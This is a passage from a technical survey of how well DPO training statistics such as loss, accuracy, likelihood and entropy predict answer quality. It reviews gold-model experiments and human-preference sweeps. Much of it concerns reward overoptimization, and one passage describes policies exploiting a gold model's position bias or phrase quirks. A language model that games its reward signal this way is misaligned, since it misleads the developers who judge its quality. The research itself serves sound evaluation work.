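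Training changes length and quality at the same time, so the length effect $\phi$ may be hard to separate from the checkpoint strengths $\theta$. It can help to sample extra concise and detailed answers from the reference model and assign both sets the same $\theta$ as its ordinary answers. This adds variation in length that DPO didn't cause. The instructions to be concise or detailed may also change the content, so the estimate of $\phi$ may still include the effect of those changes.

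When the baseline answers are much shorter than anything the policy writes, the developer can set $d_{c,x}$ to the reference model's length difference on each prompt instead of zero. The controlled win rate then applies to answers as long as those the model wrote before training, which is closer to the length of the answers the judge scored. If all checkpoints share $\phi$, this changes the level of the curve but not the order of the checkpoints.

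An invented run shows why one win rate is not enough. Let $\phi = 0.63$, ignore differences between prompts, and suppose that each checkpoint exceeds the baseline's length by the same amount on every prompt:

| | $\theta_c$ | Extra length (multiples of $s$) | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.5 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| Early checkpoint | −0.4 | 1 | 52% | 40% |
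| Final checkpoint | −0.6 | 2 | 50% | 35% |

The raw win rate rises by a large amount early and then plateaus, much like in the dialogue run of Park and colleagues. The controlled win rate rises two points and then falls below its starting level. A developer with only the raw figures might keep the final checkpoint, since it scores nearly as well as the early one.

Reporting only the controlled figures would hide how much they depend on the regression. At the final checkpoint the correction removes 15 points, so a modest error in $\phi$ could change the conclusion. If the extra length consists of useful explanations, the raw figure may be closer to people's preferences. Mean length shows when a large correction is likely. It also matters to users because longer answers take more time to read and cost more to generate.

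Published results often omit the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate or the mean answer length. In their main results, Liu and colleagues report controlled win rates and mean lengths but not raw win rates. DPO raised one Llama 2 model's controlled win rate from 6.56 to 6.70 percent while its answers grew by 21 percent, but readers can't see how much the extra text raised the judge's scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, reports standard and length-controlled scores side by side. Both are computed from the same answers and verdicts, so adding the second score takes no further calls to the judge.

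## Experiments with a simulated ground truth

An LLM judge's win rate can differ from what people prefer, even with length control. Some researchers avoid this problem by using a large model to define true quality. The same model labels the training pairs and later scores the trained policies, so the scores reflect exactly the preferences behind the data. This lets researchers test whether a policy that ranks preference pairs well also writes good answers, though using one model for both steps is a weakness when the aim is to measure human preferences.

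### A model in place of the human rater

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. Their gold model was a reward model with six billion parameters. The procedure was:

1. A policy writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one.
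3. A smaller proxy reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from 90,000 of these comparisons. Another 10,000 serve as a test set.
4. The researchers optimize answers against the proxy and score the results with the gold model.

The labels are always consistent with the gold scores, so a perfect classifier would reach 100 percent accuracy. Human raters disagree with each other, so the maximum accuracy on real data is lower, and it is hard to know how far a given accuracy falls below it.

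Gao, Schulman and Hilton also compared each proxy's validation loss with the gold score of the answers it picked out of 1,000. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss did equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Validation loss may therefore indicate how well a separate reward model chooses among another model's answers. In DPO, the same model ranks the pairs and writes the answers, and its loss may be less informative about how well it writes.

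### The Google DeepMind experiment

Tang, Guo and colleagues adapted the design to direct alignment algorithms in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They compared offline training on a fixed set of pairs with online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers for a proxy model to label. Both used the same loss.

The gold model was an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that the first is better. Tang and colleagues trained it on four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They then used it to relabel the same training pairs. The policies and the proxy preference models for online training each had 770 million parameters. The proxy models were trained on the relabelled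 pairs. The reference model was an SFT model trained on both the chosen and the rejected answers.

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss because it works with either source of answers, whereas PPO needs fresh samples. In the general form that their appendix gives, the loss on a pair is

$$(\beta\Delta - 0.5)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is again the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$, or 5 nats at the paper's default $\beta$ of 0.1. The main text instead prints a target of $\beta/2$. That must be a slip, because it would make a higher $\beta$ allow more drift, and the paper describes the opposite.

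The printed definition of KL divergence also has its ratio upside down. It averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the policy's answers, which gives minus the reverse KL and can never be positive. It should average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The error doesn't seem to have affected the measurements, which Tang and colleagues made by applying the Rao-Blackwellized estimator described earlier, in the right direction, to one sampled answer for each of 256 prompts.

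The measure of quality was a win rate over 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The baseline was a policy trained online with labels from the gold model, so it had access to the true preferences throughout training. The other policies had only indirect access, through a proxy or a fixed dataset.

In both online and offline training, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarization and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the online advantage. They also treated KL as a common budget for the two methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had warned against this kind of comparison because different methods can reach the same improvement at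 very different KL values, but the difference in peak win rates doesn't depend on comparing the methods by KL.

### Better classifiers, worse writers

One possible explanation for the gap was that offline policies were poor classifiers. To test this, Tang and colleagues measured implicit-reward accuracy, which is how often $\Delta$ was positive on the relabelled dataset pairs.

| | Accuracy on dataset pairs | Peak win rate |
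|---|---|---|
| Offline policy | Rises from 50% to 60–70% | Lower |
| Online policy | Stays near or below 50% | Higher |
| Proxy preference model | About 70–90% | Does not write answers |

The proxy models were better classifiers than the offline policies, so they may have given online training a better signal. But the online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones while ranking the dataset pairs no better than chance, so a developer choosing between the two policies by accuracy would have picked the worse one.

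An invented prompt with four possible answers shows how this can happen. The dataset contains only two of them, the chosen and the rejected answer. Of the other two, one is better than both and one is worse than both. The win rate is measured against a baseline that always gives the chosen answer, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Probability of | Chosen | Rejected | Better | Worse | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
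| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 35% |
| Policy A | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 20% |

Policy A makes the chosen answer 7.5 times less likely and the rejected one only 5 times less likely, so it ranks the pair incorrectly, while policy B ranks it correctly. But policy A hardly ever writes either answer, so how it ranks them has almost no effect on its quality.

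This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of accuracy as a measure, because online training does not train the model to classify a fixed dataset. For someone monitoring a DPO run, it matters more whether accuracy and win rate move together within offline training. Tang and colleagues plotted the two against each other for a single offline run per dataset and found little correlation, though they give no coefficient.

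Overoptimization alone could produce this result. Suppose an offline run has these five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 60% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Win rate | 20% | 30% | 32% | 27% | 21% |

The correlation between accuracy and quality is 0.13 over the whole run, but 0.95 over the first three checkpoints and −0.99 over the last three. In a run like this, accuracy would rise with quality until the peak, then keep rising as quality declined. Accuracy can therefore be useful early in training even if the overall correlation is weak, though the developer would need another measure to know when that stage had ended.

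Sampling error may also have made the relationship look weaker than it is. An accuracy of 65 percent on 256 pairs has a standard error of 3.0 points. If the checkpoints' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points and each estimate used a fresh sample of pairs, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57. Tang and colleagues could have reduced this error with little extra compute by scoring more pairs, since measuring accuracy doesn't require generating new answers.

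They conclude that raising accuracy by changing the loss, the architecture or the model size is unlikely to improve answers much. A single run per dataset, with one policy size and one loss, can't establish that. The accuracies also never went much above 70 percent, although 100 percent was possible with these labels, so a policy that fitted the preferences far better might behave differently. And because these were training pairs, a policy could raise its accuracy by memorizing them, so accuracy on held-out pairs may be a better predictor of answer quality.

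Tang and colleagues also sampled pairs of answers from each policy and checked whether the implicit reward ranked them as the gold model did, which is perhaps a more revealing test. Neither the online nor the offline policies did significantly better than chance at any point in training. The offline policies had learned something about the dataset pairs, but it didn't carry over to their own answers, which determine the win rate.

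### Falling probability of chosen answers

The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell in all runs, most of all in the offline ones. Tang and colleagues note that this rules out a common view of these losses as fine-tuning that makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The offline policies often raised their accuracy by making both less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected answers.

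Tang and colleagues trained the reference model on both answers in every pair, so some decline in the answers' likelihood was to be expected. With a reference model trained this way, the average log-ratio over the dataset answers is roughly minus the forward KL, so it can't be positive. As a policy drifts, the answers must become less likely on average, and the chosen ones can gain only if the rejected ones lose more. The size of the decline varies with the dataset, and Tang and colleagues cite other work in which it was milder.

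The online policies improved while the probability of chosen answers fell, so the decline alone does not show that a policy got worse. In the four-answer example, the chosen answer loses more probability under policy A than under policy B, even though A is the better policy.

### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues also tested whether better data would close the gap. They saved every pair and its label from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. When they shuffled the pairs, the resulting policies were little better than ordinary offline ones, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they came close to the online policies. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm.

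The two runs used the same loss and the same pairs, but in a different order. In the original order, each pair came from roughly the policy that was about to train on it. After shuffling, an early policy might train on answers that only a much later version would write. The quality of the final policy therefore depended on how close the answers in each pair were to what the policy would have written at that point in training. Neither the loss nor the accuracy measures this closeness.

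High-quality answers didn't help either. Tang and colleagues generated both answers in each pair with the final online policy and labeled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs produced policies only slightly better than the SFT model and much worse than the online policy. In theory, IPO should improve on the policy that generated its data, but the theory assumes that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the dataset. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, which is also the policy at the start of training.

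Two other changes had limited effects. With a loss that only raises the probability of the chosen answer, online training kept its advantage except on the Chatbot Arena data. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, reached higher peaks, and the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as model size increased. The larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size was not the only difference. Tang and colleagues ran the accuracy comparisons only on the 770-million-parameter policies.

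### What a gold model leaves out

The main advantage of the design is that the judge makes no errors. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 1 by definition and can't change as the policy drifts. A faulty judge therefore can't explain a weak correlation between accuracy and win rate in such an experiment.

A gold model's preferences differ from people's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment covers only the gap between a proxy and the gold labels, not the gap between those labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue confident answers, for example, a policy that learns to sound confident will appear to improve, and the experiment will show less overoptimization than human raters would see.

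A policy can also learn the gold model's quirks directly. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models still favoured answers based on their position after training on randomly ordered pairs, and that online training could easily exploit this. They fixed the problem by running the model on each pair in both orders and comparing the two results. A preference for certain phrases would be harder to detect than one for position, and the baseline policy had the best opportunity to learn it because it trained on the gold model's own labels. Another policy could then lose to the baseline because it lacked those phrases, even if people preferred its answers.

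One way to check for such quirks is to repeat an experiment with a different gold model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) does this in a reinforcement learning study of how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the improvement in true reward. The trends were similar with a second gold model, and also when a GPT judge's win rate replaced the gold reward. The study measures the accuracy of a separate reward model, so the check supports the gold-model method more than any particular claim about DPO.

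Other limitations are specific to the Google DeepMind experiment. Its policies are small by current standards. All its prompts came from the training split, so the win rates don't show how the policies would do on new prompts. The gold model had also trained on the pairs it relabelled. Some of its labels may therefore repeat individual human raters' choices that it memorized, including their mistakes, while its judgments of the policies' new answers reflect only its general preferences. That would weaken the link between accuracy and win rate for a reason unrelated to the policies' training.

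The choice of IPO also matters because its loss rises again once $\Delta$ passes its target, while the DPO loss keeps falling however large $\Delta$ becomes. If the labels never contradict each other, DPO has no finite stopping point, so it could drift further while its accuracy barely changes. Tang and colleagues still expect their results to apply to DPO, because in earlier work the two losses gave similar win rates at a given KL.

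### Later experiments with DPO

More recent experiments with simulated raters have used DPO and larger policies. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model offline on summaries of Reddit posts. The gold model was an eight-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with human labels on 75.2 percent of validation pairs. It labelled the training data and compared the policy's summaries with the chosen summaries on 512 evaluation prompts.

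At a $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants reached their best win rate after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined as KL grew. Tang and colleagues also found that quality rose and then fell, and this result extends theirs to DPO, a larger policy and prompts from outside the training set. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare accuracy with win rate, so their experiment doesn't test the weak correlation between the two.

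The paper's KL values may be too high. Its printed estimator resembles k3 but adds $e^{h} - 1$ where k3 has $e^{-h} - 1$, so the added term no longer averages to zero. In the one-token example from earlier, the estimate would average 1.008 nats instead of 0.368. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method levelled off at a root KL of about 5.5, or a KL of roughly 30 nats. If their code follows the printed formula, the true divergence could be at most about 3.3 nats. The formula may contain a misprint, and the order of the checkpoints is probably right in either case.

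Their results on Anthropic's dialogue data also show how much the choice of gold measure can matter. These are win rates against the dataset's chosen answers:

| | Trained reward model | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |

The length penalty looks slightly helpful when the reward model scores the answers and very harmful when the GPT-4 judge does. The judge may be favouring long answers, or the reward model may be missing content that the shorter answers left out. With only one of these gold measures, the experiment would have given a clear answer about the penalty and would not have shown the disagreement.

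Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation of why it matters who wrote the answers. Early in training, when $\Delta$ is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart, and the last term resists large changes. If the current policy generated both answers, the last term's gradient is on average proportional to that of the reverse KL, so it restrains drift. If the answers come from a fixed dataset, the last term restrains changes only on similar text. As the policy moves away from that text, the loss has less control over the policy's output.

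Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy and used a reward model of the same size as both labeller and scorer. They collected new pairs during training, either after each epoch or at every step, so their experiment provides little evidence about purely offline runs. Like Tang and colleagues, they found that the source of the answers matters. Their method draws some pairs from two altered versions of the current policy, one that exaggerates the changes training has made so far and one that partly reverses them. They prove that, with an idealized version of this sampling, a step that lowers the DPO loss also raises the true objective, apart from a second-order error. When both answers always come from the current policy, the direction that lowers the loss can differ from the one that raises the objective. In the experiments, their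 method reached a higher gold reward at a lower KL than the alternatives, and when they collected pairs after each epoch, it needed over 40 percent less labelling and computing.

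## Training sweeps on human preference data

Real preference labels, unlike those from simulated raters, can contradict each other, and in an ordinary DPO project the judge that scores the policy usually differs from the people or the model that labelled the pairs. Three studies from 2024 compared training statistics with answer quality under these conditions. In all three, the statistics poorly predicted which checkpoint gave the best answers, but one study also found a stretch of training in which an offline statistic tracked quality well.

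### Sixty-three runs on Reddit summaries

In their 2024 overoptimization paper, Rafailov and colleagues used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. They first fine-tuned each model on Reddit summaries, then trained it with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 runs. Each run made a single pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries. They measured loss, accuracy, KL and win rate on 256 held-out prompts. For win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summary with the one in the dataset.

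For all three losses, win rates at the end of training rose with KL up to a point and then fell. The one-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the others at the same $\beta$ and scored worst, and its win rate began to decline almost immediately. The largest model did best, and its win rate showed little or no decline with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted these results with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF:

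$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and the win rate takes the place of the gold reward $R$. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and a fall without favouring this particular formula. The end of training provides only seven points for each combination of loss and model size, and each win rate has a standard error of about three points. As printed, the formula also gives zero at zero drift, although an untrained policy would win some comparisons.

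Most runs with a low $\beta$ reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the epoch, and then win rates fell while KL kept rising. A quarter of an epoch is 23,000 pairs, or 180 update steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150 of those. The sweep has no earlier checkpoints, so some runs may have peaked even sooner. The dialogue run of Park and colleagues peaked before the quarter mark, while the Llama model of Nguyen and colleagues peaked somewhat after it.

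Rafailov and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC, and win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to Pythia or to summaries. The Gemma 2 check did not include loss or accuracy.

### Loss and accuracy against win rate

Across the checkpoints of the main sweep, implicit-reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO had a weak positive correlation, which disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues looked at each model size separately. Larger models separate the pairs better and also write better summaries, so pooling the sizes creates a correlation even if accuracy can't identify the better of two checkpoints of the same model. Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be:

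| Accuracy / win rate | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 58% / 20% | 60% / 24% | 62% / 20% |
| Medium model | 62% / 36% | 64% / 40% | 66% / 36% |
| Large model | 66% / 46% | 68% / 50% | 70% / 46% |

The correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.87 across all nine checkpoints but zero within each model. A developer who used accuracy to choose a checkpoint would pick each model's third checkpoint and lose four points of win rate.

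Pooling can also hide a real relationship if accuracy tracks quality only before the peak, as in the earlier five-checkpoint example. Many of the loosely constrained runs had already peaked at their first checkpoint, so the sweep contains few measurements from before the peak, when accuracy was most likely to be useful. The negative result is therefore most convincing for the later part of training. With only 256 prompts, sampling noise further weakens any correlation.

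The training loss did no better than accuracy at predicting win rates. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with pretraining, where a lower loss does go with better performance. But the comparison is harder to interpret for loss than for accuracy, because the DPO loss includes $\beta$. Take a policy that has raised $\Delta$, the difference between the two log-ratios, to 10 nats on a pair:

| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
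|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss at $\Delta = 10$ | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.007 |

The policy is the same in all three columns, and so is the quality of its answers. A plot that combines seven values of $\beta$ might show no pattern even if loss predicted win rate perfectly at each value. Accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. The sweep is therefore stronger evidence against accuracy than against loss.

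Conversely, runs with different $\beta$ in Kruzhilov's experiments had nearly equal losses but very different win rates. Together, these results show that loss is not a reliable way to compare runs with different $\beta$. They do not establish whether loss can rank the checkpoints of a single run.

The average chosen reward in the DPO log did have a visible relationship with quality. In the forward-KL plot of Rafailov and colleagues, described earlier, win rates rose and then fell as this reward declined. A developer can't locate the peak from the log alone, because the same win rate occurs on both sides of it. They would have to use a judge at least once to find the peak, which might shift with the model size or the loss.

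### Early agreement between ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues tracked a single run, which avoids the problems of pooling. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, after searching over learning rate, batch size and $\beta$. At intervals they measured ranking accuracy and the win rate against the reference model. The win rates came from 500 answers to training prompts, judged by AlpacaEval's GPT-4 annotator. They measured drift as the distance between the current and starting weights.

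Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting weights, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Test loss was still falling at this stage, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the drop in win rate.

A common rule for choosing a checkpoint is to keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Chen and colleagues used this rule whenever an analysis needed only one checkpoint. Their win-rate measurements end at that checkpoint, and the win rate had already declined by then, so stopping earlier would have given a better model.

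The early stage is the best case for an offline measure of quality in any of these studies, but it covers only the part of training before the win rate peaked, in one model on one dataset. Ranking accuracy also changed little in absolute terms. By the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The original Pythia model ranks about 47 percent of these pairs correctly. If the fine-tuned reference model was similar, the corrections added at most about five points, minus any pairs that the policy unlearned. A single accuracy measurement on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.6 points. Reusing the same pairs at every checkpoint reduces the noise in the differences, but a developer would still want several thousand pairs to see when the curve flattens.

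The finding also doesn't necessarily apply to the implicit-reward accuracy in a DPO log, which can rise much faster than ranking accuracy. Anyone relying on the early agreement has to compute ranking accuracy separately.

Weight distance takes little compute to measure because it needs no samples, but it is an awkward measure of drift. Two changes of the same size can affect a model's answers very differently, and the distance can't be converted into nats. The distance at which ranking accuracy and win rate diverged can't be used as a limit for another model, or even for the same model trained with a different optimizer.

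In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. Let $c$ be the log of the reference model's probability of the rejected answer divided by its probability of the chosen one, so that $c$ is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Their loss replaces the usual margin with

$$m_\gamma = \beta\left(\Delta + (\gamma - 1)\,c\right).$$

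Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0$, the reference model drops out of the loss, and training pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. If $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, such a pair starts with a margin of −1 at $\gamma = 0$ and +1 at $\gamma = 2$. The push on the pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m_\gamma)$, which is 0.73 at $\gamma = 0$ and 0.27 at $\gamma = 2$.

Chen and colleagues trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was at least 1.25, where the reference model had the most influence. This fits the result from the single run, but it is based on four of the nine models. They suspect that once a model is far from the reference model, increasing the margin damages the writing ability it acquired in pretraining. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't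 test it against others, such as the drift toward answers outside the dataset.

The study also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Accuracy was nearly useless in the Pythia sweep, but a related measure worked for a while in this study. The useful stage came early, and many runs in the sweep had already passed it by the first measurement. Differences between the two accuracies could explain the rest of the discrepancy.

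### The likelihood of chosen answers

DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely. Because this looks like a fault, several developers, including those of Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron, add a term to the loss that rewards the policy for giving chosen answers a high probability. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a higher likelihood goes with better answers.

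They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The larger is five times the size of the largest Pythia. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, with six settings for each. One of the two datasets was UltraFeedback, which has 62,600 pairs. An epoch on it takes about 1,960 steps in batches of 32, and they recorded results every 50 steps, which gives about 39 readings per run, enough to see where a curve turns.

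The gold measure was a closed reward model that ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. It scored answers to 433 prompts from both the policy and a competitor, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo. The win probability is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two scores. Four other competitors gave similar curves, but the same reward model scored them all, so any bias it has would affect every comparison.

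Win probability did not reliably rise with the likelihood of chosen answers. It peaked at intermediate likelihoods. The typical error of a quadratic fit was lower than that of a straight line by 24 percent for the smaller model and 26 percent for the larger one. An extra coefficient always improves a fit, but here it removed more than 40 percent of the variance that the straight line left unexplained. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent points.

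A wide gap between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers did not guarantee quality either. Shi and colleagues measured this gap using log-probabilities averaged over tokens, without subtracting the reference model's, so it is close to the reward margin but not identical. The best checkpoints had moderate likelihoods for both kinds of answer. With DPO and IPO, runs with very large gaps tended to get worse after about 1,000 steps, or 32,000 pairs. This is not far from the 23,000 pairs at which many Pythia runs had their best measured win rate, although the models and data were very different.

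They also added the likelihood term to DPO at four strengths and three values of $\beta$. When the term barely changed the likelihood of chosen answers, it also barely changed the win probability. At other settings, it could raise the likelihood too far. The term is useful for controlling the likelihood, but a developer needs another way to find the right level.

How high the likelihood should be depends on what the developer wants from the model. Shi and colleagues tested factual recall on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, and checkpoints with a higher likelihood did better. The trend was similar when GPT-4o graded the answers in place of a word-overlap measure. Likelihood can thus predict factual recall fairly well but win probability poorly. Someone building a question-answering system might reasonably stop training at a different checkpoint from someone building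 a writing assistant.

### Entropy and probability mass as warning signs

If a moderate fall in likelihood helps and a large one hurts, developers need a way to tell when the fall is too large. Shi and colleagues propose two indicators, both computed from the ten most likely next tokens.

The first is a drop in entropy after an initial rise. A position with only two plausible tokens shows why this might happen. Suppose training steadily lowers the probability of the token that appears in the chosen answer:

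| Probability of the chosen answer's token | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

As probability shifts from one token to another, entropy rises until the two are equally likely and then falls. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability rose together early in training. Entropy later fell, and its turning point often coincided with that of the win probability.

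The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. With the hinge loss, the first sign never appeared because entropy kept rising, but probability shifted to less likely tokens and the answers got worse. Shi and colleagues link this to more random output, including answers that switch language partway through.

The effect on users may be larger than the reported win probabilities suggest. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and only from the most likely tokens that together hold 75 percent of the probability. Wherever the top ten tokens hold at least that much, this setting can't select any other token. A user who samples at temperature 1.0 without a cutoff would be exposed to the leaked probability much sooner.

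Neither sign has a threshold that other developers could adopt. The scale of the entropy is also unclear, because the printed formula uses base-2 logarithms, which gives a maximum of 3.32 for ten tokens, while a footnote puts the maximum at 1. The direction in which entropy changes is more useful than its value. But entropy can also fall because a policy has become more confident in good tokens, as the table shows when read from the middle to the left. A drop is therefore a warning mainly when the likelihood of chosen answers is also falling.

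Shi and colleagues suggest using the signs for early stopping, but their evidence comes from comparing the curves of finished runs, so the signs still need a proper test as stopping rules. In some runs on their second dataset, entropy fell and then recovered, and the win probability improved along with it. A rule that stopped at the first drop would have ended those runs too soon. The signs seem best suited to choosing which checkpoints to send to a judge, since calculating them at every step takes little compute.

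### What published models and training reports show

Released models offer another way to test offline accuracy, because some developers publish the versions from before and after DPO. Two well-known cases from 2023 are the seven-billion-parameter models Zephyr and Tulu 2. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of both on samples of public preference data:

| Ranking accuracy (%) | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO | Tulu 2 before DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
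|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, test set | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 23.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, validation set | 41.5 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic instructions | 78.9 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

No ranking accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points, so a developer who relied on that metric alone would have concluded that DPO did almost nothing to either model. The accuracies may have changed more on the training pairs, but a small change there would also be unsurprising, because DPO reversed so few rankings in the Pythia run. Most of the accuracies are below 50 percent, partly because chosen answers tend to be longer.

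Developers still report accuracy as evidence of improvement. For example, *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that makes video advertisements for TikTok. An eight-billion-parameter model first chooses a creative strategy and then writes a detailed draft, which other tools turn into a video. To collect preferences, the researchers showed users 12 videos for the same product about equally often. The output behind the best-performing video, judged mainly by click-through rate, became the chosen answer, and the output behind the worst became the rejected one. Each step had 45,000 training pairs and 5,000 validation pairs.

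| Share of validation pairs in the right order | SFT model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy selection | 49.72% | 56.48% |
| Draft writing | 50.64% | 58.34% |

Bu and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the training provides effective supervision for both steps, but the two columns contain different measures. They scored the DPO model by comparing the two answers' implicit rewards, and the SFT model by its ranking accuracy, which compares the answers' probabilities. They couldn't have used implicit rewards for the SFT model because it is the reference model, so all its implicit rewards are zero. Reporting ranking accuracy for both models would have made the comparison consistent, and the gains might well have been smaller.

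Even so, the DPO policy learned something that generalizes. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so both results are far above chance. They also look better next to the dedicated reward model, which was trained on about a million pairs of videos and reached only 60.85 percent on similar data. Noisy labels probably limit both models, since a video needed only 1,000 impressions to count. If 12 videos each had 1,000 impressions and a true click-through rate of 2 percent, the highest observed rate would on average be about 2.7 percent and the lowest about 1.3 percent, purely by luck.

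The results for the generated videos are more mixed than the accuracies. Bu and colleagues compared the DPO policy's videos with the SFT model's videos for the same prompts, using two reward models as judges. The DPO policy won 54.18 percent of comparisons under the judge trained on click data and 49.48 percent under the judge trained on human ratings of quality. The gain in accuracy therefore came with a modest improvement on one measure and none on the other. The click-trained judge is also not independent of the policy, since both learned from the same kind of clicks. But a judge this inaccurate pulls win rates toward 50 percent, so the real improvement in clicks could be larger.

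The strongest evidence comes from a live test on TikTok, in which the fully trained system raised the click-through rate by 2.72 percent and conversions per click by 2.63 percent relative to the SFT model. DPO was only the first of two training stages. It was followed by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy generates new outputs during training and reward models score them. No group in the live test saw videos from the DPO policy alone, so the test can't show whether the higher accuracy led to more clicks.

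GRPO probably contributed a good deal. It raised the win rate from 54.18 to 60.52 percent under the click-based judge and from 49.48 to 55.86 percent under the quality judge. Bu and colleagues don't report accuracy for the GRPO policy because, they say, GRPO doesn't produce an implicit reward. But a log-ratio exists for any policy with a reference model, and Tang and colleagues used log-ratios to measure accuracy for policies that also trained on their own samples. Scoring the GRPO policy on the 5,000 validation pairs for each step would show whether accuracy rose along with the win rates, without generating new videos.

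## What can be proved about low loss and high accuracy

Noise, pooled model sizes and late checkpoints could each explain part of the weak correlation between accuracy and win rate in the training sweeps. Proofs avoid these problems by establishing what a given loss or accuracy guarantees about the answers a policy will write, but these guarantees are very weak.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains a single pair, with $y_1$ chosen and $y_2$ rejected. Here are two policies, at $\beta = 1$:

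| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 |
| DPO loss | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit reward of the chosen answer | 0.59 | −2.41 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.15 | 0.91 |

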